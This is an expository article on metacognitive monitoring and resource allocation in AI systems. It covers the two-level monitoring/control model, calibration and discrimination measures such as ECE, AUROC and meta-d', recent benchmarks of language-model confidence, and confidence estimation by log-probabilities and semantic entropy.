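# Metacognitive monitoring and resource allocation in AI systems

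## What metacognitive monitoring and control mean in an AI system

Metacognition is the monitoring and regulation of one's own thinking. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word in the 1970s. People use metacognition when they sense that a forgotten name will come back to them and keep searching, or when an argument they have just finished feels wrong and they go over it again. *Metacognition* (Proust, 2025) describes a broad set of skills for planning mental effort, identifying errors, revising strategies and accepting or rejecting conclusions. AI researchers have borrowed the idea for programs that estimate how well they are doing at a task and use the estimate to choose between answering, declining, passing the case on, computing for longer and stopping.

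Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to make this a general design principle for AI. They argue that engineers now set the amount of computation crudely. When a trained model is in use, engineers limit its computation based on practical considerations such as cost. During training, they stop when the loss, the error score that training reduces, stops falling. Neither rule adjusts to the individual case. A system that monitored its own state could use more computation on problems that are hard, or where a mistake would be serious, and less on everything else. Chuprov and colleagues expect such systems to be more accurate, secure and efficient.

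For that to work, four things have to be true.

- The system carries a usable signal of its own likely errors. Something measurable has to differ between the cases it gets right and the cases it gets wrong, before anyone supplies the right answer.
- The system can act on that signal. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial Metacognition*, points to a theorem about classifiers on which even a very accurate error detector need not raise overall accuracy. Knowing that a label is wrong does not settle which label is right.
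- The gain exceeds the overhead. The monitor and the controller use up computation too.
- The arrangement survives an attacker. Anyone who can shape a system's input can also try to shape what the monitor reads.

These premises can fail separately, and research has not covered them equally. Chuprov and colleagues observe that most current work is on detecting errors in a model's output, and that far less is on what to do after finding them.

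### Two levels and two directions of flow

The terms "monitoring" and "control" come from the study of human memory. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) split cognition into an object level, which does the task, and a meta level, which holds a model of the object level, something like a running simulation. The object level has no model of the meta level. Monitoring updates the meta level's model with information from the object level. Through control, the meta level starts, continues or stops an object-level process, or changes the process itself. Nelson and Narens compare the two to using a telephone handset, where listening is monitoring and speaking is control. A speaker learns nothing about the other end just by speaking, so a system with control still needs separate monitoring.

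A student preparing for an exam decides how well to learn each item, allowing for some forgetting before the test. Nelson and Narens call this target the norm of study. After studying an item for a while, the student judges how well they have learned it. If the judgment falls short of the norm, the student spends more time on the item, perhaps with a different technique, and then judges again. Once the judgment reaches the norm, the student moves on. In this example, monitoring is judging how well an item has been learned, and control is allocating study time.

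This loop can run as designed and still fail if the monitoring is inaccurate. In an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio, people were told to study each item until they were sure of being 100% correct on a coming recall test, but they recalled only 49%. Nelson and Narens thought that people sometimes judge an item while it is still in short-term memory, and their preliminary results suggested that judgments made after a brief delay predicted later recall better. Even accurate monitoring doesn't determine how learners should use their study time. On the older account, learners work to close the gap between their present state and mastery. Metcalfe and Kornell (2005) argued that this account could not explain newer data, and proposed that learners work in a "region of proximal learning", on material just beyond their present grasp.

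A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes the next token from the text so far, adds it to that text, and runs again. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024), in *Imagining and building wise machines*, note that nothing in this process feeds back from later layers of the network to earlier ones and that the model does not explicitly plan ahead, although some planning does emerge, such as choosing the rhymes of a poem. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Every token requires another run of the network, so these steps considerably increase the computation needed for an answer, which makes their length worth controlling.

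Shakarian describes a system called EDCIM that fits the two-level model closely. At the object level, a language model turns a mathematical word problem into equations. A set of rules acts as the monitor, checking the output for signs of error. When a rule fires, the system exercises control by calling on a more powerful language model to make the correction. The monitor is rather poor, with a precision of 0.488, which means that fewer than half of the outputs it flags are wrong. The system as a whole still reaches an accuracy of 0.877. A false alarm triggers an extra call to the more powerful model, which may well leave a correct answer unchanged. Shakarian does not give the accuracy of either model alone, so the two figures show that a weak signal is compatible with good results, but not how much the signal contributed to them.

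The object level can be learning as well as question answering. In *AI Training Manager* (2026), the object level is a training run, and a program above it monitors the run and makes corrections within set bounds.

### Hard cases for the definition

Nelson and Narens also described three arrangements that fall short of their model. The first has no feedback. The second is "spylike", with information about the system but no power over it. In the third, two parts exchange information as equals, so neither is the meta level of the other. These distinctions make most of the doubtful cases in AI easier to classify.

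| Case | Monitors its own performance? | Controls its own computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No, it measures a room | No, it switches a heater |
| Fixed time limit | No | Yes |
| Output probability that nobody uses | At most | No |
| Language model told to "reflect" | Only if its verdicts track its errors | Yes, since the new text changes what follows |
| Separate guard program | Yes, if it assesses the model's work | Yes, if it can block or redirect |

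The thermostat is a harder case because it does close a feedback loop, but it doesn't estimate how well its own processing is going. Philosophers have debated a similar case, and Proust reports the objection that if unconscious feedback were enough for metacognition, keeping one's balance would have to count, which critics find absurd. Defenders reply, in part, that metacognition assesses the quality of informational work, such as remembering, categorizing or solving a problem. The same reply applies to machines. A thermostat that measured accuracy instead of temperature would qualify. In a doctoral thesis, Armand likens metacognition to such a device, a "reliability thermostat" that holds accuracy at a desired level by adjusting effort.

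A rule that halts every computation after ten seconds is control without monitoring. It is also a baseline that a metacognitive system has to beat. Chuprov and colleagues treat it as the special case of their formal objective in which the controller always picks the same mode and uses no resources itself. If all the cases are about equally hard, such a rule will be difficult to improve on.

An image classifier typically computes a score for each possible label, and a program can take the label with the highest score and discard the scores. The system then has no meta level for the scores to inform, and they are merely facts about it, like the chip's temperature. If the program logs the scores and an engineer reads the log once a month, this is monitoring without control, as with Nelson and Narens's spy, at least for the case at hand. *AI Awareness* (2025) describes a similar arrangement in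 an autonomous vehicle, where a subsystem supervises operating parameters and reports errors, and classes it as passive monitoring. Ji, Grossmann and Karimi (2026), in *Metacognition Should Be the Scientific Framework for Bounded and Effective Self-Governance*, use a stricter test and call monitoring metacognitive only when its result is available for later evaluation or control. By that test, adding a line of code that sends every case scoring below 0.6 to a person makes the score part of a metacognitive system.

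Then there is the language model with an instruction to reflect on its answer and revise it. This is what the word often refers to in current papers. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey of the field, find that "metacognition" frequently describes plain reflection and revision, which matches the psychological concept only loosely. The reflection is more text from the same token-by-token process. It certainly has an effect, since every later token depends on it, but the instruction does nothing to guarantee that it carries information about errors. Ji and colleagues write the requirement as a chain:

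$$u \rightarrow z \rightarrow a \rightarrow h_{t+1}$$

Here $u$ is intermediate material, such as a draft, a reasoning trace or a set of sampled answers; $z$ is an assessment, based on $u$, of how well the work is going; $a$ is the action that a control policy selects in response; and $h_{t+1}$ is the state the system carries forward if it learns from the episode. A reflection prompt produces plenty of $u$, but without a valid $z$ the result is only rewriting. The practical test is to measure whether the model revises its wrong answers more often than its right ones.

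Information flows in both directions between a model and a separate guard program that inspects its requests or outputs and can block them. Whether this counts as *self*-monitoring depends on where one draws the edge of the system. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agentic language model, one that takes actions in the world, as the model plus its "harness", the ordinary code that wraps around it and controls how it is called. Under that definition, a guard inside the harness is part of the system. Ji and colleagues likewise allow the regulation to sit inside the model, in scaffolding around it, or across several models, tools and people. The broad reading is better, if only because the proposal's main evidence depends on it. In the federated learning case study of Chuprov and colleagues, a central server judges updates that arrive from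 other machines. But as with the thermostat, a guard that only compares requests with a list of forbidden words is measuring the requests and has no estimate of how the model is doing.

Johnson and colleagues list debate between independently trained AI systems among the ways to engineer metacognition. Even on the broad reading, such a system has a meta level only when something else, perhaps a judge or a rule about when to trust the outcome, monitors the debate and determines what follows from it. Two debaters with equal standing are like the two department chairs in Nelson and Narens's example, in that neither is at a meta level relative to the other.

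### Self-correction and consciousness

Chuprov and colleagues use "metacognition" to mean directing computation ahead of time and only where a case needs it. By this definition, self-monitoring plus error correction is not enough. They object to generating several answers and then using a verifier to select the best, which improves results but multiplies the computation required and is often too slow for real-time or safety-critical uses.

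That line is not sharp. Nelson and Narens count confidence in an answer already given as monitoring, so a judgment made after the answer still qualifies. EDCIM also corrects errors after the fact. Whether the extra work is selective matters more than when it happens. A system that rechecks all of a thousand answers is following a fixed policy, like the ten-second rule. If it uses a signal that takes little compute to pick out two hundred of them and rechecks only those, it is allocating effort by its own estimate of where the errors are.

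Metacognition is easier to separate from consciousness in AI systems than in humans. Proust describes one camp that ties human metacognitive control to conscious feelings, such as the feeling of knowing, and another that requires an explicit judgment about one's own uncertainty. Research on AI metacognition does not require either. Ji and colleagues define metacognition by function, as the capacity to monitor, evaluate, control and adapt one's own activity, and exclude conscious introspection from the definition. An error detector that reroutes hard cases meets this definition whether or not it is conscious.

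Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about their own memories as behavior to check against later test results. They compare introspection to a telescope. Early astronomers assumed that it gave a true view, whereas a student of optics examines the telescope itself to find out what it gets right and how it distorts. When a language model writes that it is 90% sure, that statement should likewise be treated as an output to check, by counting how often the answers that come with it are right.

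### Who argues for it

The advocates agree on the two levels but want different things from them. Johnson and colleagues start from human wisdom and focus on intractable problems, such as those with conflicting values or situations far outside past experience, where no calculation yields the answer. In their account, people handle these problems with simple strategies (rules of thumb, stories about cause and effect) and a higher layer that seeks missing information, chooses between conflicting strategies, and checks whether the outcome makes sense. In one of their examples, a leading cardiologist consults a much more junior colleague because the colleague knows the patient's history better. They hope for AI that is more robust, explainable, cooperative and safe. They are not aiming to save computation, and even suggest that a wise AI, with more computation available than a brain has, might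 rationally put far more effort into a problem than a person would.

Shakarian's approach is closer to engineering. He studies "cues", signals that take little compute to obtain and indicate that something has gone wrong. He sorts them by source: a model trained to predict another model's errors, disagreement with alternative models for the same task, a critic that gives feedback in words, or a consistency check. He defines the field as the study of systems that can "self-monitor and/or regulate resources", which includes systems that do only one of the two. In a position paper, he, Chuprov and colleagues call for both self-monitoring and resource regulation, with efficiency as the central concern.

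Ji and colleagues aim for self-governance of generative AI, and they consider the people around the model as important as the model itself. A valid warning signal may still fail because the interface hides it, users misread it, or nobody is responsible for acting on it. In their example, an automated classifier has turned down a loan applicant, and a program can compute that a certain rise in income would reverse the decision. Metacognition, in their sense, covers deciding whether to present, qualify or withhold that advice, given how uncertain it is and whether the applicant could follow it.

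The movement is smaller than the number of papers suggests, because Shakarian is an author on two of these four papers, and Grossmann and Karimi are authors on the other two. All four argue for a research direction, and only Chuprov and colleagues present an experiment of their own. Johnson and colleagues base their case for safety on a finding that people with wise metacognition care more about the common good, and on the hope that machines will be similar, which is weak support. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* is an essay from the AI alignment community whose author is more guarded about the side effects, expecting better metacognition to help with alignment research but also to raise general capabilities and speed progress toward AI that improves itself.

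### The same thing under other names

Chuprov and colleagues themselves raise the obvious objection that AI systems already have metacognitive monitoring and control under other names. For example, some networks stop early on easy inputs. Engineers also choose a small model for one domain and a large one for another, so they allocate resources at deployment rather than during use. Ji and colleagues add related procedures that are not called metacognitive, including selecting between reasoning paths, revising after feedback, and coordinating with search tools.

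The objection is stronger than the researchers it targets acknowledge. Chuprov and colleagues cite stopping a training run when the loss levels off as a rudimentary practice, but it is already a small metacognitive loop by Nelson and Narens's standard, because a measurement of the system's own performance flows up and a command to stop flows down. The term "metacognition" is not new to AI either. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (2016), which covers attempts to build general models of the mind in software, found that many of these architectures support metacognition in theory, but that its usefulness had been demonstrated only in limited domains. One architecture, Metacat, applied it to analogies in a deliberately tiny world.

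Chuprov and colleagues grant that existing methods are promising, but argue that each is a bespoke answer to an isolated problem and that the lack of a common theory holds the field back. This seems right, but it doesn't fully justify using the word "metacognition", because a shared name does not produce a shared theory, and researchers don't yet agree on what the word means. Liu and colleagues collect definitions in current use for language models, and a system could meet any one of the following three without meeting the others. One defines metacognition as the ability to evaluate competence from internal representations. Another defines "metacognitive confidence" as a model's internal belief that it knows a claim, whether or not the claim is true. The third, for "meta-reflection", requires that the model keep up its performance by changing strategy when the task changes, with observable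 evidence that it did so.

The two-level model is useful in a more modest way, as a set of questions to ask about any method: what does it measure, what does the measurement change, and what would happen if the measurement were wrong? Researchers who work only on confidence scores have little reason to ask what the measurement changes, and those who work only on cutting computation can easily forget to ask what is being measured. Considering error detection and control together makes the imbalance between them clear. The model also changes what counts as a good monitor. EDCIM's error rules look like a failure when judged alone, and Shakarian sensibly concludes that a cue should be judged within the system that uses it.

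A common theory would also need results that carry over from one setting to another. One example would be a bound on how unreliable an error signal can become before acting on it stops helping, proved once and then confirmed for a classifier that abstains, a language model that calls a larger one and a server that rejects suspect updates. Chuprov and colleagues list theory linking detection to correction, security and resource use as future work, so their answer to the objection is still a plan for research.

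## How the quality of self-monitoring is measured

Researchers must quantify an error signal's reliability before they can prove how unreliable it can become before it stops helping. In most methods, a system first answers a set of questions and gives each answer a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 for the chance that the answer is right. Someone marks the answers, and a researcher compares the confidences with the marks.

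Stated confidence can agree with the correctness of answers in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the actual frequency of right answers. In a well-calibrated system, about 80% of the answers given with a confidence of 0.8 are right. Discrimination, which psychologists call metacognitive sensitivity, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a participant who discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated, reporting 100% confidence on every right answer and 99% on every wrong one.

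### Three scores and an example

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the usual measure of calibration. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b)-\text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$ and $N$ is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each confidence $c_i$ and the mark $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

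$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

For both, lower is better. The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC}=P(c_{\text{right}}>c_{\text{wrong}})+\tfrac{1}{2}P(c_{\text{right}}=c_{\text{wrong}})$$

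An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation.

Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 700 right. System A reports a confidence of 0.70 on every answer, while System B reports 0.95 on its right answers and 0.75 on its wrong ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Calibration error | 0 | 0.26 |
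| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1.0 |

A's answers all fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.70. B's fall into two. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.05 in the upper bin and 0.75 in the lower bin, where every answer is wrong, so B's error is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.75 = 0.26. This figure depends on the choice of bins. With the same answers and confidence levels, a single bin from 0.5 to 1 would mix B's right and wrong answers and lower the error to 0.19.

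Suppose a controller can send 300 of the 1,000 answers to a person for checking. With B, it can catch all 300 wrong answers by sending every answer with confidence below 0.85. With A, it can only pick at random, which catches about 90 errors and misses about 210. B is the better basis for control, even though its calibration error is far worse than A's.

B's numbers would still mislead anyone who took them literally. A user who saw 0.75 on a wrong answer might well accept it, and a rule to answer whenever confidence exceeds 0.7 would allow every wrong answer. Recalibration can correct this by using a set of marked answers to fit a function from reported confidence to observed frequency. For B, the function maps 0.95 to 1 and 0.75 to 0, and both the calibration error and the Brier score fall to 0. For A, the only input is 0.70 and the best output is also 0.70, so recalibration can't separate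 A's right answers from its wrong ones. The correction to B lasts only while new cases resemble the marked ones, so a distribution shift can undo it.

The Brier score also reflects this difference when it is split into its terms. It equals a miscalibration term, minus a resolution term for how much accuracy varies between confidence levels, plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A scores 0 − 0 + 0.21 = 0.21, and B scores 0.17 − 0.21 + 0.21 = 0.17. B's whole score comes from miscalibration, which can be corrected afterwards.

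Real systems also show, in milder form, that a less accurate model can be more useful if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) tested four small open models on 5,000 trivia questions, using the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the model's confidence in it. Gemma-2 answered 62.7% of the questions correctly and Llama-3-Instruct 58.4%. But on the half of the questions where each model was most confident, Llama-3-Instruct answered 82.8% correctly and Gemma-2 80.1%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) found that an AI adviser with an accuracy of 0.55 and an AUROC of 0.99 could be more useful to a human decision-maker than advisers with an accuracy of 0.66 and weaker discrimination.

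### Separating self-monitoring from skill

Each of these scores depends on the difficulty of the task as well as the quality of the monitor. A model that always says 0.9 has a calibration error of 0 on a test where it gets 90% right, and of 0.3 on a harder test where it gets 60% right. Difficulty affects AUROC less directly, because the evidence behind an answer is also the evidence for judging it. On an easy task, right answers mostly rest on strong evidence and the rare errors on weak evidence, so they are easy to tell apart. On a hard task, the evidence is weak throughout, and many right answers are lucky guesses that no monitor working from the same evidence could distinguish from wrong ones.

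Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, handles this by measuring skill and self-monitoring in the same unit. Take a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. The theory assumes that each sentence produces an amount of internal evidence $x$, which varies from one sentence to the next. For negative sentences the values form one bell curve, for positive sentences another, both with a standard deviation of 1. The model answers "positive" when $x$ exceeds a criterion $c$. The distance between the two curves is $d'$ ("d-prime"), and the answers alone are enough to estimate it:

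$$d'=z(\text{hit rate})-z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is the share of positive sentences that the model labels positive, and the false-alarm rate is the share of negative sentences that it labels positive. The function $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, $d'$ is about 2.

Skill and caution are separate in this model, so a system can demand more evidence before it says "positive" without getting better or worse at telling the sentences apart. When Servajean and Servajean told language models that one of the two answers was risky, GPT-5's criterion moved away from the risky answer in all three tasks.

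Confidence comes in through the distance between $x$ and the criterion. Evidence far from the criterion makes an error unlikely, and an ideal observer reports high confidence there and low confidence close to the criterion. For any given $d'$, the theory therefore predicts how often an ideal observer's right and wrong answers will receive each confidence rating. To measure a real system, the researcher works backwards and finds the value of $d'$ at which an ideal observer would have produced the ratings the system actually gave. This value is meta-$d'$, and dividing it by the real $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

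$$M=\frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

An M-ratio of 1 means that confidence uses all the information that went into the answer. A ratio below 1 means that some of that information was lost before the confidence report, and a ratio of 0 means that the ratings are no better than chance. A ratio above 1 means that confidence uses information that the answer did not, such as evidence that arrived after the system answered.

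A simulation in *metasignal* (2026), which presents a Python package for these measures, shows that the highest achievable AUROC can be well below 1. The simulated observer receives 800 noisy readings, answers according to the sign of each one and bases its confidence on the size, so it is designed to use all the evidence. Its AUROC is only 0.762, but its M-ratio is 0.955, close to the value of 1 expected from a very long run.

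Servajean and Servajean applied the method to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had removed a "the" from it. Each model handled 10,000 to 20,000 sentences per task and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The M-ratios ran from about 0.65 to 0.90, so every model's confidence tracked its errors and every model lost some of the available information. Five of the nine combinations show what the ratio adds:

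| Model and task | $d'$ | AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5, missing "the" | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5, speech or writing | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, positive or negative | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-Medium-2508, speech or writing | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

GPT-5 looks much better at judging itself on sentiment than on speech and writing when measured by AUROC. Its M-ratio barely changes, which suggests that most of the difference in AUROC comes from the task. The two measures rank the models in the last two rows differently, with DeepSeek higher on AUROC and Mistral higher on M-ratio.

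Servajean and Servajean recommend meta-$d'$ wherever it applies, and they are right for comparing monitors. But a controller has to use the confidence signal as it is. DeepSeek's confidence on sentiment would separate errors from correct answers better than Mistral's on speech and writing, regardless of how much of the difference is due to the easier task. AUROC on the cases a system will meet is therefore the better guide to whether control can work. The M-ratio is more useful for finding out why control fails, since a low ratio suggests a better monitor would help, while a ratio near 1 with a poor AUROC means the system needs better evidence.

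A low M-ratio does not prove that the monitor is faulty. In the simulations of *Confidence is detection-like in high-dimensional spaces* (2024), observers who considered more hypotheses than the experimenter had in mind showed lower metacognitive efficiency with no loss of accuracy. Language models may well be such observers, since they can produce any text even when the experimenter is interested in only two answers.

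### Open questions, scales and marking

Computing meta-$d'$ requires a choice between two alternatives. A model that answers "Who painted this?" in its own words makes no such choice, so it produces no hits or false alarms from which to compute $d'$. Some researchers get around this by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two kinds of input and confidence as the response. Cacioli points out that $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forces their ratio close to 1. Any remaining differences between models reflect how unevenly their confidence varies rather than their metacognitive efficiency.

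An earlier version of Cacioli's own paper made this mistake. The current one replaces the M-ratio with the share of uncertainty about correctness that confidence removes:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r}=\frac{I(\text{correct};\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

This measure divides the mutual information between correctness and confidence by the entropy of correctness, which is the total uncertainty about whether an answer is right. System A would score 0 and System B would score 1. The four open models scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on the trivia questions. The measure works for any answer format, but it does not remove the effect of task skill as the M-ratio does. Here it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

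The same objection applies to part of *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which also computes $d'$ from confidence. Its M-ratios of 0.62 to 0.92 for six models are therefore hard to interpret, but its findings on how models use a confidence scale don't depend on them. Asked for a number from 0 to 100, each model gave one of its three most common values at least 78% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' ratings stayed near the top. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right and wrong answers somewhat better than the usual 0 to 100, with about the same task accuracy. A low self-monitoring score can therefore be partly due to the scale.

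A self-monitoring score also depends on how the model's confidence is obtained. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) found that missing information lowered a model's confidence by about 4.8 points, which is sensible, but changing the prompt's format also lowered it by 3.2 points. Conflicting information made no significant difference. Researchers can also read confidence from token probabilities instead of asking the model for it. According to *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025), this tends to give better discrimination than a stated number.

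Every measure here depends on marking answers correctly, which is difficult for open-ended text. Cacioli's first scoring program required a close match with a listed answer, so it missed right answers when some models put the name inside a longer sentence. A comparison with 1,200 human judgments showed that it had missed 53% of one model's right answers and 26% of another's. Earlier versions of the paper had reported that the more accurate a model was, the less informative its confidence was, without exception. With better marking, the correlation was −0.80 on the trivia questions, with only four models, and zero on a second set of questions. Cacioli has withdrawn the claim. About 18% of the answers that the improved program rejects are right.

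### The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery

One way to avoid confidence scales is to have the model make a decision about its answer. Cacioli (2026), in *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, does this with 524 items in six areas: learning, metacognition, social cognition, attention, executive function and prospective regulation, meaning the choice of a strategy before answering. In the first five, the model answers a forced-choice question, then decides whether to keep or withdraw the answer and whether to bet that it is right. The main score, the withdraw delta, is the difference between two withdrawal rates:

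$$\Delta=P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{withdraw}\mid\text{right})$$

A model that withdraws half of its wrong answers and a tenth of its right ones has a delta of 40 points. A model that keeps all its answers or withdraws them all has a delta of 0.

Cacioli ran the battery on 20 models current in early 2026 and sorted them into profiles. Five models, four of them from Google's Gemini family, kept at least 95% of their answers whether right or wrong. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 91–99% of its answers, although it scored 100% on four of the five tasks. Eight models withdrew selectively, with average deltas from 21 points for Gemma 3 12B to 39 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The remaining six fell between these categories. Seventeen of the 20 models got all six adversarial learning items wrong, and they kept and bet on all of those answers.

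Larger models were not consistently better. On the metacognition task, delta fell with size in the Qwen family, rose in the GPT-5.4 family and stayed flat in Gemma. The sixth task let models ask for a hint or decline to answer, but Sonnet almost never did either. This is an early sign of a gap between how models judge their own answers and how they act, which the MIRROR benchmark examines more closely.

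Across the battery's 20 models, the correlation between accuracy and average delta is 0.16, which Cacioli describes as approximate independence. This does not support the claim, made elsewhere in the same paper, that the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring are "largely inverted". The paper also cites the inverse ranking from *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* as evidence for that claim, but Cacioli later withdrew that result. Independence is still a useful finding, because it means an accuracy leaderboard is little help in predicting which model will flag its own mistakes.

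Some individual scores are fragile too. Sonnet's highest delta, 93 points, comes from the executive function task, where it got only two of the 88 items wrong. Excluding that task lowers its average delta from 39 points across five tasks to 26 across four. Claude Opus 4.6 got all 88 right, so it had no errors to withdraw and its delta for that task can't be computed. The battery ran each item once per model, and moving the cut-offs between profiles by five points would reclassify nine or ten of the 20 models. The profiles describe extreme behavior well enough, but small differences in rank mean very little.

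*Before You Interpret the Profile* (Cacioli, 2026) later rechecked the same data to see whether each model's decisions carried any information at all, much as clinical psychologists screen a personality questionnaire for people who agree with everything before they interpret the answers. Cacioli judged the signals of DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen 80B Think and Gemma 1B uninformative. Among the other 16 models, the average correlation between keeping an answer and being right was 0.18, which is real but so weak that a controller relying on it would miss many errors. The screen is also lenient. In a test with artificial response patterns, it passed one that kept 80% of answers at random, so a model that passes may still have no usable signal.

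### Reasoning models and their own errors

*A trade-off between reasoning ability and metacognitive sensitivity in large language models* reports that larger reasoning models, which write out their steps before answering, were more accurate than smaller ones but no more sensitive to their own errors. The study ran five experiments with 17 models from five families, and in some families the smallest model was the most sensitive. The study attributes this to the larger models' long, nearly deterministic reasoning, which improves answers but makes them harder for the model to evaluate. Small models trained on the reasoning of large ones acquired the same weakness. However, the tasks were narrow, and Liu and colleagues note that all of them involved manipulating digits.

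Evidence from other tasks is mixed. Cacioli's reanalysis includes two pairs of models that differ within each pair mainly in reasoning training, and this training seems to have had opposite effects in the two pairs. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 94.6% of its right answers, while the related V3.2 withdrew 8.6%. Qwen 80B Think kept 97.4% of its wrong answers, while the version without reasoning training kept 78.2%. Both changes make the signal less useful, because DeepSeek-R1 is too cautious and Qwen 80B Think is too confident.

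The meta-$d'$ results of Servajean and Servajean do not show a general penalty for reasoning. GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, had M-ratios of 0.83 to 0.87, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with reasoning switched off, had 0.65 to 0.71. Mistral's M-ratio of 0.90 on sentiment was about as good as GPT-5's. These models differ in far more than reasoning, so the comparison can't isolate its effect. A cleaner test would be to run one model on the same two-choice questions with reasoning on and off, and compare the M-ratios.

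*Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) argues that self-monitoring on reasoning problems needs different measurements from self-monitoring on factual recall. People can check their memory to tell whether they know a capital city, but the natural way to find out whether they can solve an equation is to start solving it. If a model does the same, its confidence partly reflects how well the solution went, so its self-monitoring score may rise because its reasoning improved, even if its monitoring did not.

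## How a model estimates whether it is right, and what the estimate tracks

Researchers have to estimate a language model's confidence in an answer, which they do by reading its output probabilities, comparing several of its answers to the same question, asking it how confident it is, or training a small predictor on its activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output. Some of these methods take ten times as much compute as others. They can give different estimates for the same answer because they measure different things.

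### Output probabilities

Before writing each token, a language model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If its answer to a question $x$ consists of the tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$, the average log-probability is

$$\bar{\ell}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(w_t\mid x,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

The average log-probability of an answer's tokens is close to 0 when the model gave every token a high probability, and it falls as the tokens become less likely. The model already computes these probabilities, so averaging them takes almost no extra computation. But the average is available only after the model has written the answer, too late to avoid the computation spent on a bad one, and some commercial services do not return the probabilities.

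Nguyen (2026), in *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs*, compared this signal with several others on three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. One came from a classifier trained on about 1,000 marked examples to predict whether the model will answer correctly, using only an embedding of the question (a list of numbers that represents its meaning). Another came from asking the model a yes/no question before it answered.

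| Signal | AUROC, MMLU-Pro | AUROC, TriviaQA | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-probability | 0.68 | 0.78 | 1.5–4.8 s, including the answer |
| Yes/no question to the model | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.5–0.8 s |
| Classifier on the question | 0.66 | 0.55 | under 0.001 s |

MMLU-Pro has ten-option exam questions, and TriviaQA has open-ended trivia questions. The classifier was trained on MMLU-Pro, where it did about as well as log-probability. On TriviaQA it did little better than chance, while log-probability did better than it had on MMLU-Pro. Nguyen's explanation is that the classifier had learned which topics are hard on one test, whereas log-probability measures something about the model's own writing. A language model marked between 74% and 97% of the MMLU-Pro answers, and a second one disagreed with it on 13% of a sample. A difference of 0.02 in the table therefore means little,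 but the classifier's drop on TriviaQA is too large for marking errors to explain.

Combining the signals did not help. A plain average of all of them lowered the AUROC for one model, Qwen, from 0.71 to 0.52, because the weak signals diluted the strong one.

One weakness of log-probability is that it depends on wording. If a model is certain that the capital of Australia is Canberra but equally likely to say so in four different ways, no single version has a probability above 0.25. Another weakness is that a reasoning model's steps usually contain the final answer before the model states it, so the last few tokens are likely to have a high probability whether or not the steps are right.

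### Agreement between samples

Sampling several answers and comparing their meanings gets around the problem of wording. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the best-known version, semantic entropy, in 2023. The model answers the same question several times, with enough randomness for its answers to vary. A second model then checks whether pairs of answers imply each other, and groups those that do into clusters $C_1,C_2,\dots$ with the same meaning. Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over the clusters:

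$$SE(x)=-\sum_k p(C_k\mid x)\,\ln p(C_k\mid x)$$

In the simplest version, $p(C_k\mid x)$ is the share of samples in cluster $k$. Suppose that ten samples give the capital of Australia as "Canberra" three times, "It's Canberra" twice, "The capital is Canberra" once, "Sydney" twice, "Sydney, I believe" once and "Melbourne" once. Treated as six different strings, they have an entropy of 1.70. Grouped by meaning, they form three clusters with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1:

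$$SE=-(0.6\ln 0.6+0.3\ln 0.3+0.1\ln 0.1)\approx 0.90$$

If all ten answers had meant Canberra but each had been worded differently, the entropy of the strings would have been 2.30, the highest possible for ten samples, and the semantic entropy would have been 0.

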